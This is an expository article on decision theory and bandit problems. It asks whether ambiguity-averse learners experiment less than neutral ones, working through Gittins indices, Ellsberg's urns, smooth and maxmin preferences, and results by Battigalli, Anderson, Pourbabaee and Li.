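# Whether ambiguity-averse learners experiment less in bandit and learning problems

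## Bandit problems, unknown probabilities and aversion to ambiguity

In statistics and economics, a bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser learns only by choosing them. The usual illustration is a hospital with an established treatment that cures 55 per cent of patients with some disease and a new treatment whose cure rate nobody knows. Patients arrive one after another, and each gets one of the two. Giving the new treatment exposes the current patient to unknown odds, but the result helps the doctors with every later patient. They learn nothing from giving the old one, since they already know its cure rate.

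Economists distinguish *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from *ambiguity*, where it is uncertain which probabilities apply. Many people show *ambiguity aversion*, meaning they prefer options with known probabilities to comparable options with unknown ones. An ambiguity-averse doctor might well avoid a new treatment, and so never find out how good it is. But the doctor also has an extra reason to try the treatment, because trying it is how to remove the ambiguity. So it is not obvious whether ambiguity-averse learners experiment less than others, and the answer has to start from what a learner without the aversion would do.

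### Exploring and exploiting

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, once nicknamed one-armed bandits, so their options are called arms. A safe arm is one whose payoff distribution the learner already knows. Exploration, or experimentation, means choosing an arm at least partly to learn from its result, while exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on present information. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) describe the medical version as a conflict between learning and earning, because doctors must give some patients worse treatments to identify the best one.

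The value of learning depends on how much future payoffs count. Most models multiply a payoff by a discount factor below one for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per patient, a cure a hundred patients from now counts about 37 per cent as much as a cure today.

An example with two patients shows why a lower expected payoff now can be worth accepting. Suppose the new treatment cures either 80 per cent of patients or 20 per cent, and the doctor gives each possibility a probability of one half. She is an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian, which means she holds a single probability distribution over the possible cure rates (her prior), revises it by Bayes' rule, and cares only about the average number of cures. The new treatment gives the first patient a 50 per cent chance of being cured, five percentage points lower than the old one.

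If the first patient recovers, the probability that the true rate is 80 per cent rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected cure rate for the second patient becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first patient does not recover, the expected rate falls to 0.32 and the doctor goes back to the old treatment. Starting with the new treatment therefore yields 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 1.115 expected cures, against 1.10 for using the old one twice. The doctor loses 0.05 expected cures on the first patient and gains 0.065 on the second. With a discount factor below about 0.77, the gain no longer outweighs the loss.

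### The Gittins index

For longer problems the calculation branches too fast to do by hand, and for decades statisticians thought the general problem hopeless. John Gittins and David Jones solved it in the 1970s by pricing each arm separately. The Gittins index of an unknown arm is the sure payment per period that makes a learner indifferent between taking that payment and playing the arm with the option to stop. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it from a recursive formula:

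$$V = \max\{\, m - \lambda + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V'],\; 0 \,\}$$

Here *m* is the arm's expected payoff under current beliefs, λ the sure payment, γ the discount factor, and *V′* the value of the same problem after one more result. The zero is the value of stopping. A learner who stops learns nothing more about the arm, so she has no reason to return to it. The index is the smallest λ at which *V* is zero.

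Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, state that if the arms are independent and an arm's state changes only when the learner plays it, a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks the arm with the highest index. They summarise the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In one of their examples, a searcher already holds a prize of 10 and may open boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping the best prize at the end. The first box contains 14 or nothing with equal chances, and the second contains 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. The second box is worth much less on average (3.6 against 7), but the searcher loses only the fee if it is empty, because they still have the 10. Its index is 13, against 12 for the first box, and opening it first gives a higher expected payoff after fees, 11.4 against 11.3.

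The same asymmetry explains why a more spread-out prior raises the index. In the two-patient example, the doctor would be indifferent about trying the new treatment if the old one had a cure rate of 56 per cent. This break-even rate would be 50.7 per cent if the new treatment's possible rates were 40 and 60 per cent, and 60.7 per cent if they were 10 and 90, although the average is 50 per cent each time. A wider spread increases the possible gain from the new treatment, while the doctor can limit the loss by going back to the old one if the new one seems worse.

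Yu (2011), in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions*, proved for a broad family of payoff distributions that, of two arms with the same expected payoff, the one the learner knows less about is more desirable. This extends a 1992 result by Gittins and You-Gan Wang. The effect can be large. The tables of Villar and colleagues give the following values for a treatment with an expected cure rate of one half, starting from a prior that treats all cure rates as equally likely. The first row is the Gittins index with a discount factor of 0.99. The other rows give its counterpart for a trial with a fixed end and no discounting.

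| Patients still to come | No patients seen | 1 cure in 2 | 3 cures in 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, discounted | 0.870 | 0.784 | 0.695 |
| 80 | 0.856 | 0.769 | 0.681 |
| 40 | 0.811 | 0.724 | 0.645 |
| 1 (the last) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The premium for ignorance shrinks as results come in and is zero for the last patient. It can give a treatment the higher index despite a lower expected cure rate. In the discounted case, a treatment with one cure in three patients (expected rate 0.4) has an index of 0.673, while one with five cures in ten (expected rate 0.5) has an index of 0.650. When there are instead 40 patients left, the second treatment has the higher index, by less than 0.001.

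Optimal experimentation in this sense is still limited. In simulated trials with 148 patients and true cure rates of 30 and 50 per cent, Villar and colleagues found that an average of 70 patients were cured under allocation by the Gittins index, against 59 under equal randomisation. The index moved most patients to one treatment early, and the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference statistically, against 81 per cent under equal randomisation. A learner who abandons an arm for good, perhaps wrongly, is therefore not necessarily averse to ambiguity.

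For very patient learners, the Gittins index is close to an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest average payoff still plausible given the data. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) gives a short proof for normally distributed payoffs. This optimism seems to conflict with the usual view that people find an option less attractive when they don't know its odds. In *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2019) started from this apparent contradiction to build an index that allows for aversion to uncertainty.

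### Ellsberg's urns

The evidence that people dislike unknown odds as such goes back to a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Two urns each hold 100 red and black balls, one with exactly 50 of each colour and the other with an undisclosed mix. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is the colour bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with the known mix both when betting on red and when betting on black.

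No single probability accounts for both choices. Someone who prefers the counted urn both when betting on red and when betting on black must think that red and black each have a chance below one half in the other urn. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one.

His better-known version has one urn with 90 balls: 30 red, and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would sooner bet on red than on black. Yet they would sooner bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", although adding yellow to both bets gives no reason to change sides. The pattern violates the axioms of Leonard Savage, then the standard theory of rational choice, under which people act as if they held one probability for every event. (Savage himself made the forbidden choices when Ellsberg tried the urns on him.)

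Some of Ellsberg's respondents consistently preferred the unknown urn, and he thought them no less reasonable than those who avoided it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed investment choices by 154 people who knew the probability of one outcome but only the combined probability of two others. On average, they were mildly averse to ambiguity. A standard model of ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43 per cent of the subjects, and a model with a single fixed set of probabilities better explained those of 45 per cent.

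### Three ways to value an ambiguous bet

To predict what an ambiguity-averse person does in a bandit problem, theorists need a formula for her preferences. Three formulas are widely used, and one bet is enough to compare them. An urn contains 100 balls, either 20 or 80 of them red, and the bet pays $100 if a red ball is drawn. The person considers the two compositions equally likely, and her utility is linear in money. The expected payoff is $50, the same as if the urn were known to contain 50 red balls.

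**Maxmin expected utility**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, ranks options by their expected payoff under the worst probability model in a set *C*:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)]$$

The bet is worth 20 dollars if the set consists of the two compositions, and the agent's opinion that they are equally likely does not affect this value. If the set contained only compositions with between 45 and 55 red balls, the bet would be worth 45 dollars. This makes the set hard to interpret, since a wide one can mean that the agent knows little or that she is very cautious about what she does not know.

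The **smooth ambiguity model** of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji keeps those two things apart. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, write it as

$$V(a) = \varphi^{-1}\!\left(\int \varphi\big(R(a,\theta)\big)\,\mu(d\theta)\right)$$

where *R(a,θ)* is the expected payoff of action *a* if model *θ* is true, *μ* is the agent's belief about which model is true, and *φ* expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If *φ* is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If it is concave, that is, flattening as payoffs rise, the agent loses more from the bad model than she gains from the good one. Taking the square root for *φ*, the bet on red averages √20 and √80, which gives 6.71, and squaring that gives a value of 45 dollars. As *φ* becomes more and more concave the value falls towards 20, the maxmin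 answer.

**Multiplier preferences**, developed by Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, describe a robust agent who has a working model *p₀* but distrusts it and plans against harmful deviations from it.

$$V(a) = \min_{p}\{\, \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)] + \theta\, D(p \,\|\, p_0) \,\}$$

*D* is relative entropy, a measure of how far the distorted model *p* lies from *p₀*. A low *θ* (here a number, not a model) means a lot of distrust. If the working model gives red a probability of one half and *θ* is 100, the minimising model gives red a probability of 27 per cent. The expected payoff under the minimising model is 26.9 dollars and the entropy term adds 11.1, so the bet is worth 38 dollars. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show how closely these decision rules are related to maxmin.

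With the same *θ*, the multiplier formula also gives 38 for the counted urn, so it reproduces Ellsberg's pattern only if the agent trusts the counted urn more. The smooth model represents doubt about which model in a list is right, while the multiplier formula represents fear that the working model is wrong. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* combines the two in one set of preferences.

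The figures of 20, 45 and 38 depend on the chosen set, curve and *θ*, so they are not a ranking of the three criteria by caution.

### What else can hold back experimentation

A learner may avoid an unknown arm because she is impatient, expects the arm to be bad, or dislikes risk, even if she is not averse to ambiguity. The model of Battigalli and colleagues represents these three explanations separately, with a discount factor, a belief *μ*, and a utility function *u*, and represents ambiguity attitude with *φ*. The two-patient example shows how the explanations differ.

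A doctor with a discount factor below 0.77 won't try the new treatment, whatever she thinks of unknown odds. Pessimism can also keep her from trying it. If she gives the 80 per cent rate a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, starting with the new treatment yields 1.028 expected cures, less than the 1.10 from the old one.

Pessimism and ambiguity aversion are easy to confuse. Ellsberg described people who act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates, "without actually expecting the worst." Offering the opposite bet distinguishes the two. The pessimistic doctor puts the chance of a cure at 0.44, so she must put the chance of failure at 0.56 and should be happy to bet on failure at even odds. The smooth-model agent with the square-root curve values a bet on cure and a bet on failure at 0.45 of the prize each. She turns down both, just as most people avoid the unknown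 urn for either colour.

Risk aversion is a dislike of variable payoffs even when the probabilities are known, and QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* distinguishes it from ambiguity aversion in the same way. Risk aversion has no effect in the treatment example if the doctor values each patient's outcome separately. A patient either recovers or does not, and with only two outcomes, anyone who prefers recovery will rank treatments by their cure rates. Risk aversion does matter when the safe arm pays a fixed sum. A risk-averse gambler may take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100, which is worth 50 on average, but she will do so whether the 100 depends on the counted urn or the unknown one. Experiments that compare an unknown arm only with a sure payment therefore cannot separate risk aversion from ambiguity aversion.

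Suppose the doctor is ambiguity-averse, with the square-root curve, and adds up the two patients' values, each calculated by the smooth formula. The new treatment is now worth 0.45 for the first patient, so by trying it she loses 0.10 of a cure, compared with 0.05 for the neutral doctor. The second patient's prospects after the trial are worth 0.6075, a gain of 0.0575 over the old treatment, compared with 0.065 for the neutral doctor. Ambiguity aversion has doubled the loss from experimenting but reduced the gain by only about a tenth. The loss now exceeds the gain, so she stays with the old treatment. If the old treatment is actually worse, she is in what Battigalli and colleagues call a certainty trap.

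### Updating a whole set of priors

Bayes' rule revises one prior, but a maxmin agent may have many. The usual procedure, prior-by-prior updating, applies Bayes' rule separately to every prior in the set and keeps the results as the new set. Suppose the doctor says only that the probability of the 80 per cent cure rate is between 0.3 and 0.7. Her expected cure rate for the new treatment then ranges from 38 to 62 per cent. After one cure it ranges from 58 to 74 per cent, and after one failure from 26 to 42 per cent. A single cure would persuade her to use the new treatment, since even her lowest estimate would exceed the old treatment's 55 per cent. But to produce that observation herself, she would have to try the new treatment on the first patient. Under her worst prior, this lowers the expected number of cures by 0.17, and she will not accept that loss.

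Prior-by-prior updating can also make a plan inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent no longer wants to carry out the plan she judged best. In the 90-ball urn, for example, a maxmin agent values a ticket on "black or yellow" at two thirds of the prize before the draw, because 60 of the 90 balls win whatever the mix. She values "red or yellow" at one third, because in the worst case there are no yellow balls. She therefore takes "black or yellow". Both tickets win if the ball drawn is yellow, but suppose she learns only that it is not. Updating every prior leaves the chance of black between zero and two thirds, and the chance of red between one third and one. In the worst case, her ticket is now worth nothing and the one she rejected is worth a third of the prize, so she wants to swap.

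While black and yellow were both on the ticket, the ambiguity about one cancelled the ambiguity about the other. The news removed half of that hedge, so she has not made an arithmetic mistake. The doctor with her range of priors does not have this problem, because the prior that is worst for the new treatment at the start is still the worst after any result. In general, though, the worst prior can change with the news.

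The same problem can arise without sets of priors. Battigalli and colleagues construct an example with a single belief, Bayes' rule and the smooth model. A third of the balls in an urn are black, and the share of yellow balls is either 5/12 or 1/4, with equal probability. The agent bets twice, on black or on yellow, and for a small fee she can see the colour of the first ball. Before the first draw, the best plan is to pay the fee, bet on black, and switch to yellow if the first ball is yellow. But after seeing a yellow ball, a strongly ambiguity-averse agent values the bet on yellow at 0.321 and the bet on black at 0.333, so she stays with black. An ambiguity-neutral agent would switch, since her expected payoff from yellow has risen to 0.354.

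How much experimentation a model predicts depends partly on how it assumes the agent treats her own later choices. Battigalli and colleagues assume a sophisticated agent, who foresees those choices and considers only plans that she will follow. In their example, she refuses to pay even a tiny fee to look because she realises that she would not act on what she saw. She would pay the fee if she could commit in advance to betting on yellow after seeing a yellow ball.

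## Theory of choosing between one unknown option and a known one

In the two-patient example, the ambiguity-averse doctor keeps to the old treatment, while a neutral doctor with the same beliefs tries the new one. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the reverse cannot happen in their model. If an ambiguity-neutral learner would not experiment at some belief, an ambiguity-averse learner with the same belief will not either (their Proposition 5). This holds even though the averse doctor has an extra reason to find out how good the new treatment is.

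The agent in their model repeatedly chooses from a finite set of actions. The outcomes always come from the same probability model. She does not know which model it is, but has a prior over a finite list of candidates. As in the earlier examples, she updates by Bayes' rule, values each period with the smooth formula and considers only plans that she will carry out. She adds up the values with a discount factor γ.

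An action is unambiguous for the learner if every model she still thinks possible gives it the same distribution of outcomes. She learns nothing from such an action, because each outcome has the same probability under all her models and she is assumed to learn only from her own payoffs. Most of what follows depends on that assumption.

### Why the averse learner cannot experiment more

Suppose the safe arm pays *r* per period on average and the neutral agent chooses it today. She learns nothing from it, so she has the same belief tomorrow and chooses it again. Her best plan is therefore to take the safe arm forever, which is worth *r*/(1 − γ).

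An ambiguity-averse agent with the same belief values the safe plan exactly as the neutral agent does, because its expected payoff is the same under every model. A plan that includes the unknown arm has a higher expected payoff under some models than under others, so a concave φ lowers its value to her. (By Jensen's inequality, averaging after applying a concave function gives less than averaging before.) Every plan that starts with the unknown arm is therefore worth less than *r*/(1 − γ) to her.

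If she could bind herself to a plan, the proof could stop here. But Battigalli and colleagues' agent can change her mind, so they also have to rule out that she settles into a plan that is not the best one. Suppose she follows a plan that starts with the unknown arm and is worth *V* to her. She could instead take the safe arm once and start the plan a period later. The safe arm would not change her belief, so the delayed plan is worth *r* + γ*V*. She sticks to the original plan only if

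$$V \ge r + \gamma V, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V \ge \frac{r}{1-\gamma}.$$

But every such plan is worth less than *r*/(1 − γ), so she does not follow one.

The wish to get rid of ambiguity plays no part in this proof, because in the smooth formula knowledge is valuable only because it leads to better choices later. Ambiguity aversion lowers the value of even those choices. Battigalli and colleagues explain in the working-paper version that an agent who experiments will later pick whatever the evidence favours. How much she then earns depends on which model is true, so her future payoff is ambiguous from today's perspective.

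The theorem compares an averse agent with a neutral one who has the same beliefs, utility and patience, but it does not compare two agents who are averse to different degrees. The proof uses the fact that a neutral agent's plan is the best of all plans if she cannot improve it by changing a single choice. This can fail for an averse agent because her preferences may shift over time. Battigalli and colleagues prove the comparison for any two degrees of aversion if the agents care only about the current period. Such agents never give up anything to learn, so they learn only when the ambiguous action looks best for its immediate payoff.

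### A trial bet on yellow

Battigalli and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an urn in which one third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green. In each period the agent bets on black or on yellow, and she learns only whether she won. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. She thinks it equally likely that two thirds, one third or none of the balls are yellow. Her attitude to ambiguity is φ(*u*) = −exp(−λ*u*), where a higher λ means more aversion.

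Always betting on black has an expected payoff of 1/3 per period. The alternative is to bet on yellow once, then always bet on yellow if that bet wins and always on black if it loses. The expected payoff of the first bet is 2/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the composition.

The expected payoff from each later bet depends on how many balls are yellow. If two thirds are yellow, the trial succeeds with probability 2/3, and later bets on yellow then win with probability 2/3. If the trial fails, later bets are on black and win with probability 1/3. The expected payoff is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. If one third are yellow, both colours win with probability 1/3, so the expected payoff is 1/3. If none are yellow, the trial fails, the agent bets on black, and the expected payoff is again 1/3.

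The smooth formula turns these payoffs into one value for the trial bet and one for each later bet:

$$C_1 = \varphi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac13\varphi(\tfrac23)+\tfrac13\varphi(\tfrac13)+\tfrac13\varphi(0)\right), \qquad C_2 = \varphi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac13\varphi(\tfrac59)+\tfrac23\varphi(\tfrac13)\right)$$

The agent loses 1/3 − *C*₁ on the first bet and gains *C*₂ − 1/3 on every later one. The later bets together carry a weight of γ/(1 − γ), so the trial is worth making if

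$$\gamma > \frac{1/3 - C_1}{C_2 - C_1}.$$

For a neutral agent, *C*₁ is exactly 1/3, so she loses nothing on the trial and makes it at any positive discount factor. For an agent with λ = 1, the three exponentials for the first bet are 0.513, 0.717 and 1. Their average is 0.743, and minus its logarithm gives *C*₁ = 0.297. The same steps give *C*₂ = 0.402. This agent loses 0.037 on the first bet and gains 0.069 on each later one, so she makes the trial only if her discount factor is above 0.35.

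| Aversion | Value of the trial bet | Value of each later bet | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.407 | any above 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.297 | 0.402 | above 0.35 |
| λ = 10 | 0.106 | 0.369 | above 0.87 |
| Maxmin (λ without limit) | 0 | 0.333 | none below 1 is enough |

Ambiguity aversion increases what an agent gives up by trying yellow and reduces what she gains from it. At λ = 10, she gives up 0.227 of a prize and gains about half as much as a neutral agent would. The maxmin agent never tries yellow, because under her worst models she gains nothing from the trial. An agent with any finite λ will find the trial worthwhile if she is patient enough.

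How much this matters depends on how averse people are. An agent with λ = 10 is extremely averse and would rather have an 11 per cent chance of the prize than a bet on yellow. An agent with λ = 1 values the bet as a 30 per cent chance of the prize rather than 33, and she skips the trial only if she gives the next period less than about a third of the weight of the current one. The mild aversion that Dembo and colleagues found on average would seldom prevent a first trial in this urn.

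### Stopping earlier

Mild aversion has more effect after a loss. A losing bet on yellow lowers the probability of the yellow-rich composition from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the probability of no yellow balls to 1/2. Even for a neutral agent, the expected immediate payoff of a second bet on yellow is now 0.111 of a prize below that of a bet on black, so she tries yellow again only if her discount factor is above 0.75. For an averse agent with λ = 1, the threshold is 0.81. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.78, both try yellow once, but after a loss the neutral agent tries it again and the averse one switches permanently to black.

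Battigalli and colleagues show that this holds in general when only one of the actions is ambiguous, as in a bandit with one unknown arm and any number of safe ones (Proposition 6). Under any plan she would carry out, the agent plays the unknown arm for some time, perhaps forever, and never returns to it if she leaves, because she learns nothing from the safe arms that could change her mind. If an ambiguity-neutral and an ambiguity-averse agent see the same results, they hold the same beliefs as long as both are playing the unknown arm. Proposition 5 then implies that the averse agent stops no later than the neutral one.

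By the theorem, the averse agent converges to a *self-confirming equilibrium* at least as fast as the neutral one does. In this state, her action is the best one given her beliefs, and nothing she observes contradicts them. An agent who always bets on black is in such a state. She expects to win a third of the time, and she does. Her belief about yellow may be badly wrong, but she no longer collects evidence about it.

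Proposition 7 shows that if the averse agent settles on the action that is truly best, so does the neutral one. The averse agent is therefore never more likely to settle on the best action, and can be much less likely. Suppose two thirds of the balls are yellow and the discount factor is 0.78. The neutral agent gives up on yellow only after two losses in a row, so she settles on it with probability 8/9. The averse agent with λ = 1 gives up after one loss and settles on yellow with probability 2/3, while the one with λ = 10 never tries it.

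These agents are in certainty traps if they end up with black, and the neutral agent can fall into the same trap. With a single ambiguous action, ambiguity aversion changes how likely an agent is to get stuck on a bad action, but not which actions she can get stuck on (Proposition 8). Stopping early is not always a mistake. If the urn contains no yellow balls, the neutral agent wastes two bets finding out, the mildly averse agent one, and the very averse agent none.

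Propositions 6 and 7 also assume that at least one model each agent still thinks possible will eventually predict the results of her own choices as well as the true model does. The true model need not be among those she considers. The assumption of a single ambiguous action is harder to drop, because when several actions are ambiguous, the averse agent may avoid the most ambiguous one and choose another that teaches her more.

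### A seller who never tests the high price

Battigalli and colleagues also apply their results to a pricing problem that Michael Rothschild introduced in 1974. A monopolist makes her product to order, meets one new customer per period, and offers that customer either a low or a high price. She knows that nine in ten customers will pay the low price, but she is unsure which of two models describes demand at the high price. Eight in ten would pay it under one model and nobody would under the other, and she thinks the two models are equally likely.

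The seller cannot learn from a sale at the low price whether the customer would have paid more, so the low price is the safe arm. She can find out only by asking for the high price and risking the loss of a sale.

Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and the prices are 20 and 25. The low price earns 9 per customer on average. The high price earns 12 under the first model and nothing under the second, or 6 on average. A neutral seller who tries the high price on one customer gives up 3. If that customer buys, she knows the first model is true and keeps the high price. Otherwise, she goes back to the low one. The test raises her expected profit on each later customer by 1.2, so it is worthwhile at a discount factor above 0.71.

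For an ambiguity-averse seller with the square-root φ, the high price is worth 3 on the first customer. By trying it, she gives up 6 on that customer to gain 1.16 on each later one, which is worthwhile only if her discount factor is above 0.84.

At a factor of 0.8, the neutral seller runs the test and the averse seller never does. If the first model is true, the averse seller permanently earns 3 less per customer than she could, and her sales exactly match her expectations. In that case, the neutral seller has an 80 per cent chance of discovering the better price. If her one test customer walks away, she also returns to the low price and stays there.

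### Agents who can commit to a plan

Anderson (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion using the Gittins index. In a bandit with one unknown arm and one safe arm, an ambiguity-averse agent has a lower index for the unknown arm than an ambiguity-neutral agent does (his Theorem 1), so she will give up the unknown arm for a smaller sure payment.

In the two-patient example, ambiguity aversion with the square-root φ lowers the break-even rate for the old treatment from the neutral doctor's 56 per cent to 52 per cent.

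The averse doctor's index is lower because she values the new treatment less for the current patient, not because she values learning less. If there were only one patient, she would consider the new treatment as good as a known cure rate of 45 per cent. When the old treatment's rate is between 45 and 52 per cent, she chooses the new one only because of what she may learn. For the neutral doctor, that range is slightly narrower, from 50 to 56 per cent. This fits Anderson's statement that averse agents *appear* to undervalue information from experimentation. He shows that they would pay more than neutral agents to learn the arm's true average.

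Anderson's theorem and Proposition 5 differ in what they assume about the agent's later choices. According to Battigalli and colleagues, Anderson implicitly assumes that the agent can commit to a plan. His index identifies the plan that looks best at the start, whether or not she will still want to follow it after seeing some results. The assumption makes no difference in the two-patient example, because the averse doctor would follow her plan after either result. It does matter in the earlier example, where the agent would pay to see the first ball only if she could commit to acting on what she saw.

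To prove that their index gives optimal choices, Cohen and Treetanthiploet have to assume independent arms and relax the usual definition of optimality.

Some other updating rules avoid such inconsistent preferences. Battigalli and colleagues report that their self-confirming equilibria are also stable under one of these rules, by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, which suggests that certainty traps do not come only from inconsistent preferences. Battigalli and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion would still make an agent more likely to settle on the wrong action.

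### Doubts about the noise

In the models so far, the agent does not know how good the unknown arm is, and playing it removes the ambiguity. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021), the agent instead does not trust the distribution of the random noise added to the unknown arm's average return. That average is either high (*H*) or low (*L*), and a safe arm returns *r* per unit of time, with *r* in between. She trusts her single probability *p* that the average is high. One of Pourbabaee's examples is a diagnostician with a new treatment who has to allow for the worst case because the treatment could be fatal for some types of patient.

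She has multiplier preferences with the same parameter *θ* as before, and a lower *θ* means she distrusts her working model more. Pourbabaee treats her problem as a game against an adversary called nature. At every moment she divides her resources between the arms. Nature then shifts the average of the noise against her, and the entropy term penalizes larger shifts increasingly heavily. Because she can work out nature's best move, she knows which shift to correct for when she updates *p*. She therefore has one posterior rather than a set, and she learns about the arm's average return as fast as she would without distrust.

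Nature's best move reduces the value of using the unknown arm by a fixed amount per unit of time, which Pourbabaee calls the ambiguity cost:

$$c = \frac{\rho\sigma^2}{2\theta}$$

Here σ is the size of the noise and ρ the discount rate, which is higher for a less patient agent. The cost does not depend on *p*. The value of her whole problem is then

$$v(p) = \max\left\{\, r,\;\; m(p) - c + \tfrac{1}{2\rho}\,\Phi(p)\,v''(p) \,\right\}$$

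where *m(p)* is the average return she expects from the unknown arm and Φ*(p)* measures how quickly her belief moves while she plays it. The last term is the value of what she learns. She plays the unknown arm when this value exceeds the ambiguity cost plus whatever expected return she gives up.

The solution is a cut-off. She plays the unknown arm while *p* is above p̂ and the safe arm once it is below:

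$$q = \frac{r - L + c}{H - L}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{(k-1)\,q}{k-q}, \qquad k = \tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\tfrac{8\rho\sigma^2}{(H-L)^2}}\right)$$

At the belief *q*, the unknown arm's immediate return, minus the ambiguity cost, equals the safe arm's. The cut-off lies below *q* because she will accept a temporary loss to learn. (Under Pourbabaee's formula, *q* is an upper bound on the cut-off, though he calls it a lower bound.) More distrust raises *c*, which raises both *q* and the cut-off. The cost also has a larger effect when *H* and *L* are close together, because she then gains less from finding a good arm.

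Pourbabaee plots the case *r* = 0.2, *L* = 0, *H* = 1, ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.4. An agent without distrust plays the unknown arm if she gives the high return a probability of at least 0.045. This cut-off rises to 0.066 when *θ* = 1 and to 0.32 when *θ* = 0.14. If *θ* is below 0.09, she refuses the unknown arm even when certain that its average return is 1, five times the safe return.

That could not happen in Battigalli and colleagues' model, where an agent who is certain which model is true no longer faces any ambiguity. Pourbabaee's agent never learns to trust the noise, so her distrust lowers the unknown arm's value to her for as long as she uses it. His result is therefore only partly about learning. In the plotted case, the gap between *q* and the cut-off widens from 0.15 without distrust to 0.39 at *θ* = 0.14. Like the averse doctor, this agent accepts what she reckons is a larger immediate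 loss in order to learn. She still plays the unknown arm less, because she values it so much less to begin with.

### Adding an expert

Pourbabaee then adds a second source of information, an expert who continuously reports the unknown arm's average return with some error. The agent trusts the distribution of this error and receives the reports whichever arm she is playing. The reports raise the cut-off for every combination of parameters (Proposition 16), so she is less willing to try the unknown arm. In the plotted case, with an error size of 0.3, the cut-off rises from 0.32 to 0.64 at *θ* = 0.14.

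Without the expert, an agent who leaves the unknown arm learns nothing more about it, so she is reluctant to leave. With the expert, she can collect the safe return while she waits for good news, and go back to the unknown arm if it comes. The cut-off of an agent without distrust also rises, from 0.045 to 0.15, so this effect has little to do with ambiguity aversion. Both agents need more confidence before they choose the unknown arm, but they do not necessarily learn less, since they get the expert's reports whichever arm they choose.

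She would pay the expert at most the difference between the value of her problem with the reports and its value without them. This difference is small when she is almost sure the arm is bad or almost sure it is good. It is largest at an intermediate belief above the old cut-off, where she would play the unknown arm on rather weak evidence if she had no expert.

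## Theory with several unknown options and distrusted models

Even an established treatment can be an ambiguous arm. Suppose the disease has changed since doctors measured the old treatment's 55 per cent cure rate, and the doctor now thinks the rate could be anywhere between 48 and 62 per cent. Both treatments are then ambiguous, so she can no longer avoid ambiguity by staying with the old one. The theorem that an ambiguity-averse learner experiments only where a neutral one would does not determine her choice, because it compares ambiguous actions with unambiguous ones and she has no unambiguous action.

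### An index for ambiguous arms

Li (2019), in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, studies this problem for maxmin agents, who judge every arm by the worst prior in a set. As in the classic problem, an agent with one unknown arm should play it until its index falls too low, although the index now depends on the whole set of priors. An agent with several unknown arms should still play the one with the highest index. The incentive to try an arm falls with that arm's ambiguity and rises with the ambiguity of the others.

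The two-patient example shows both effects. As before, the new treatment cures either 80 or 20 per cent of patients. If the doctor gives the higher rate a probability of 0.45, she expects a cure rate of 47 per cent for the first patient. With that probability, she is willing to start with the new treatment if the old one cures fewer than 53.1 per cent. The first row of the table has no ambiguity, the second widens the range for the old treatment, and the third also widens the range for the new one.

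| Old treatment's cure rate | Probability that the new one cures 80% | Old treatment at worst | New treatment's break-even rate at worst | First patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 55% | 53.1% | old |
| 48–62% | 0.45 | 48% | 53.1% | new |
| 48–62% | 0.35–0.55 | 48% | 46.8% | old |

In the second row, the doctor starts with the new treatment even though its expected cure rate is a percentage point below the old one's worst case. She accepts that loss because of what she may learn. (She treats every rate in the old treatment's range as a separate hypothesis, and one patient's result rules out none of them, so using the old treatment would not narrow the range.)

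A neutral doctor who went by the middle of each range would stay with the old treatment in all three rows. In the second row, then, only the averse doctor experiments. She does so because the old treatment has become less attractive to her, even though the new one has become no more attractive.

Li suggests that ambiguity might explain why people experiment so little with new technologies and consumer products. That explanation works if the new product is more ambiguous than the one people already use. If the familiar product has become the more ambiguous one, the theory predicts more experimentation.

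Ambiguity and risk also affect the index differently. In *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, Li finds that more risk in an unknown arm typically increases the incentive to experiment, while more ambiguity reduces it. The treatment example follows the same pattern. A wider spread between the new treatment's two possible rates raised the neutral doctor's break-even rate, because she could return to the old treatment after a bad result. A wider set of priors does not help a maxmin doctor in this way, because she considers only the worst prior.

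Battigalli and colleagues point out that Li varies how much ambiguity the agent perceives, whereas their own theorems hold the agent's beliefs fixed and vary her attitude toward ambiguity. The second row could describe either a doctor who has learned of new reasons for doubt or one who has become more cautious.

### When no single prior will do

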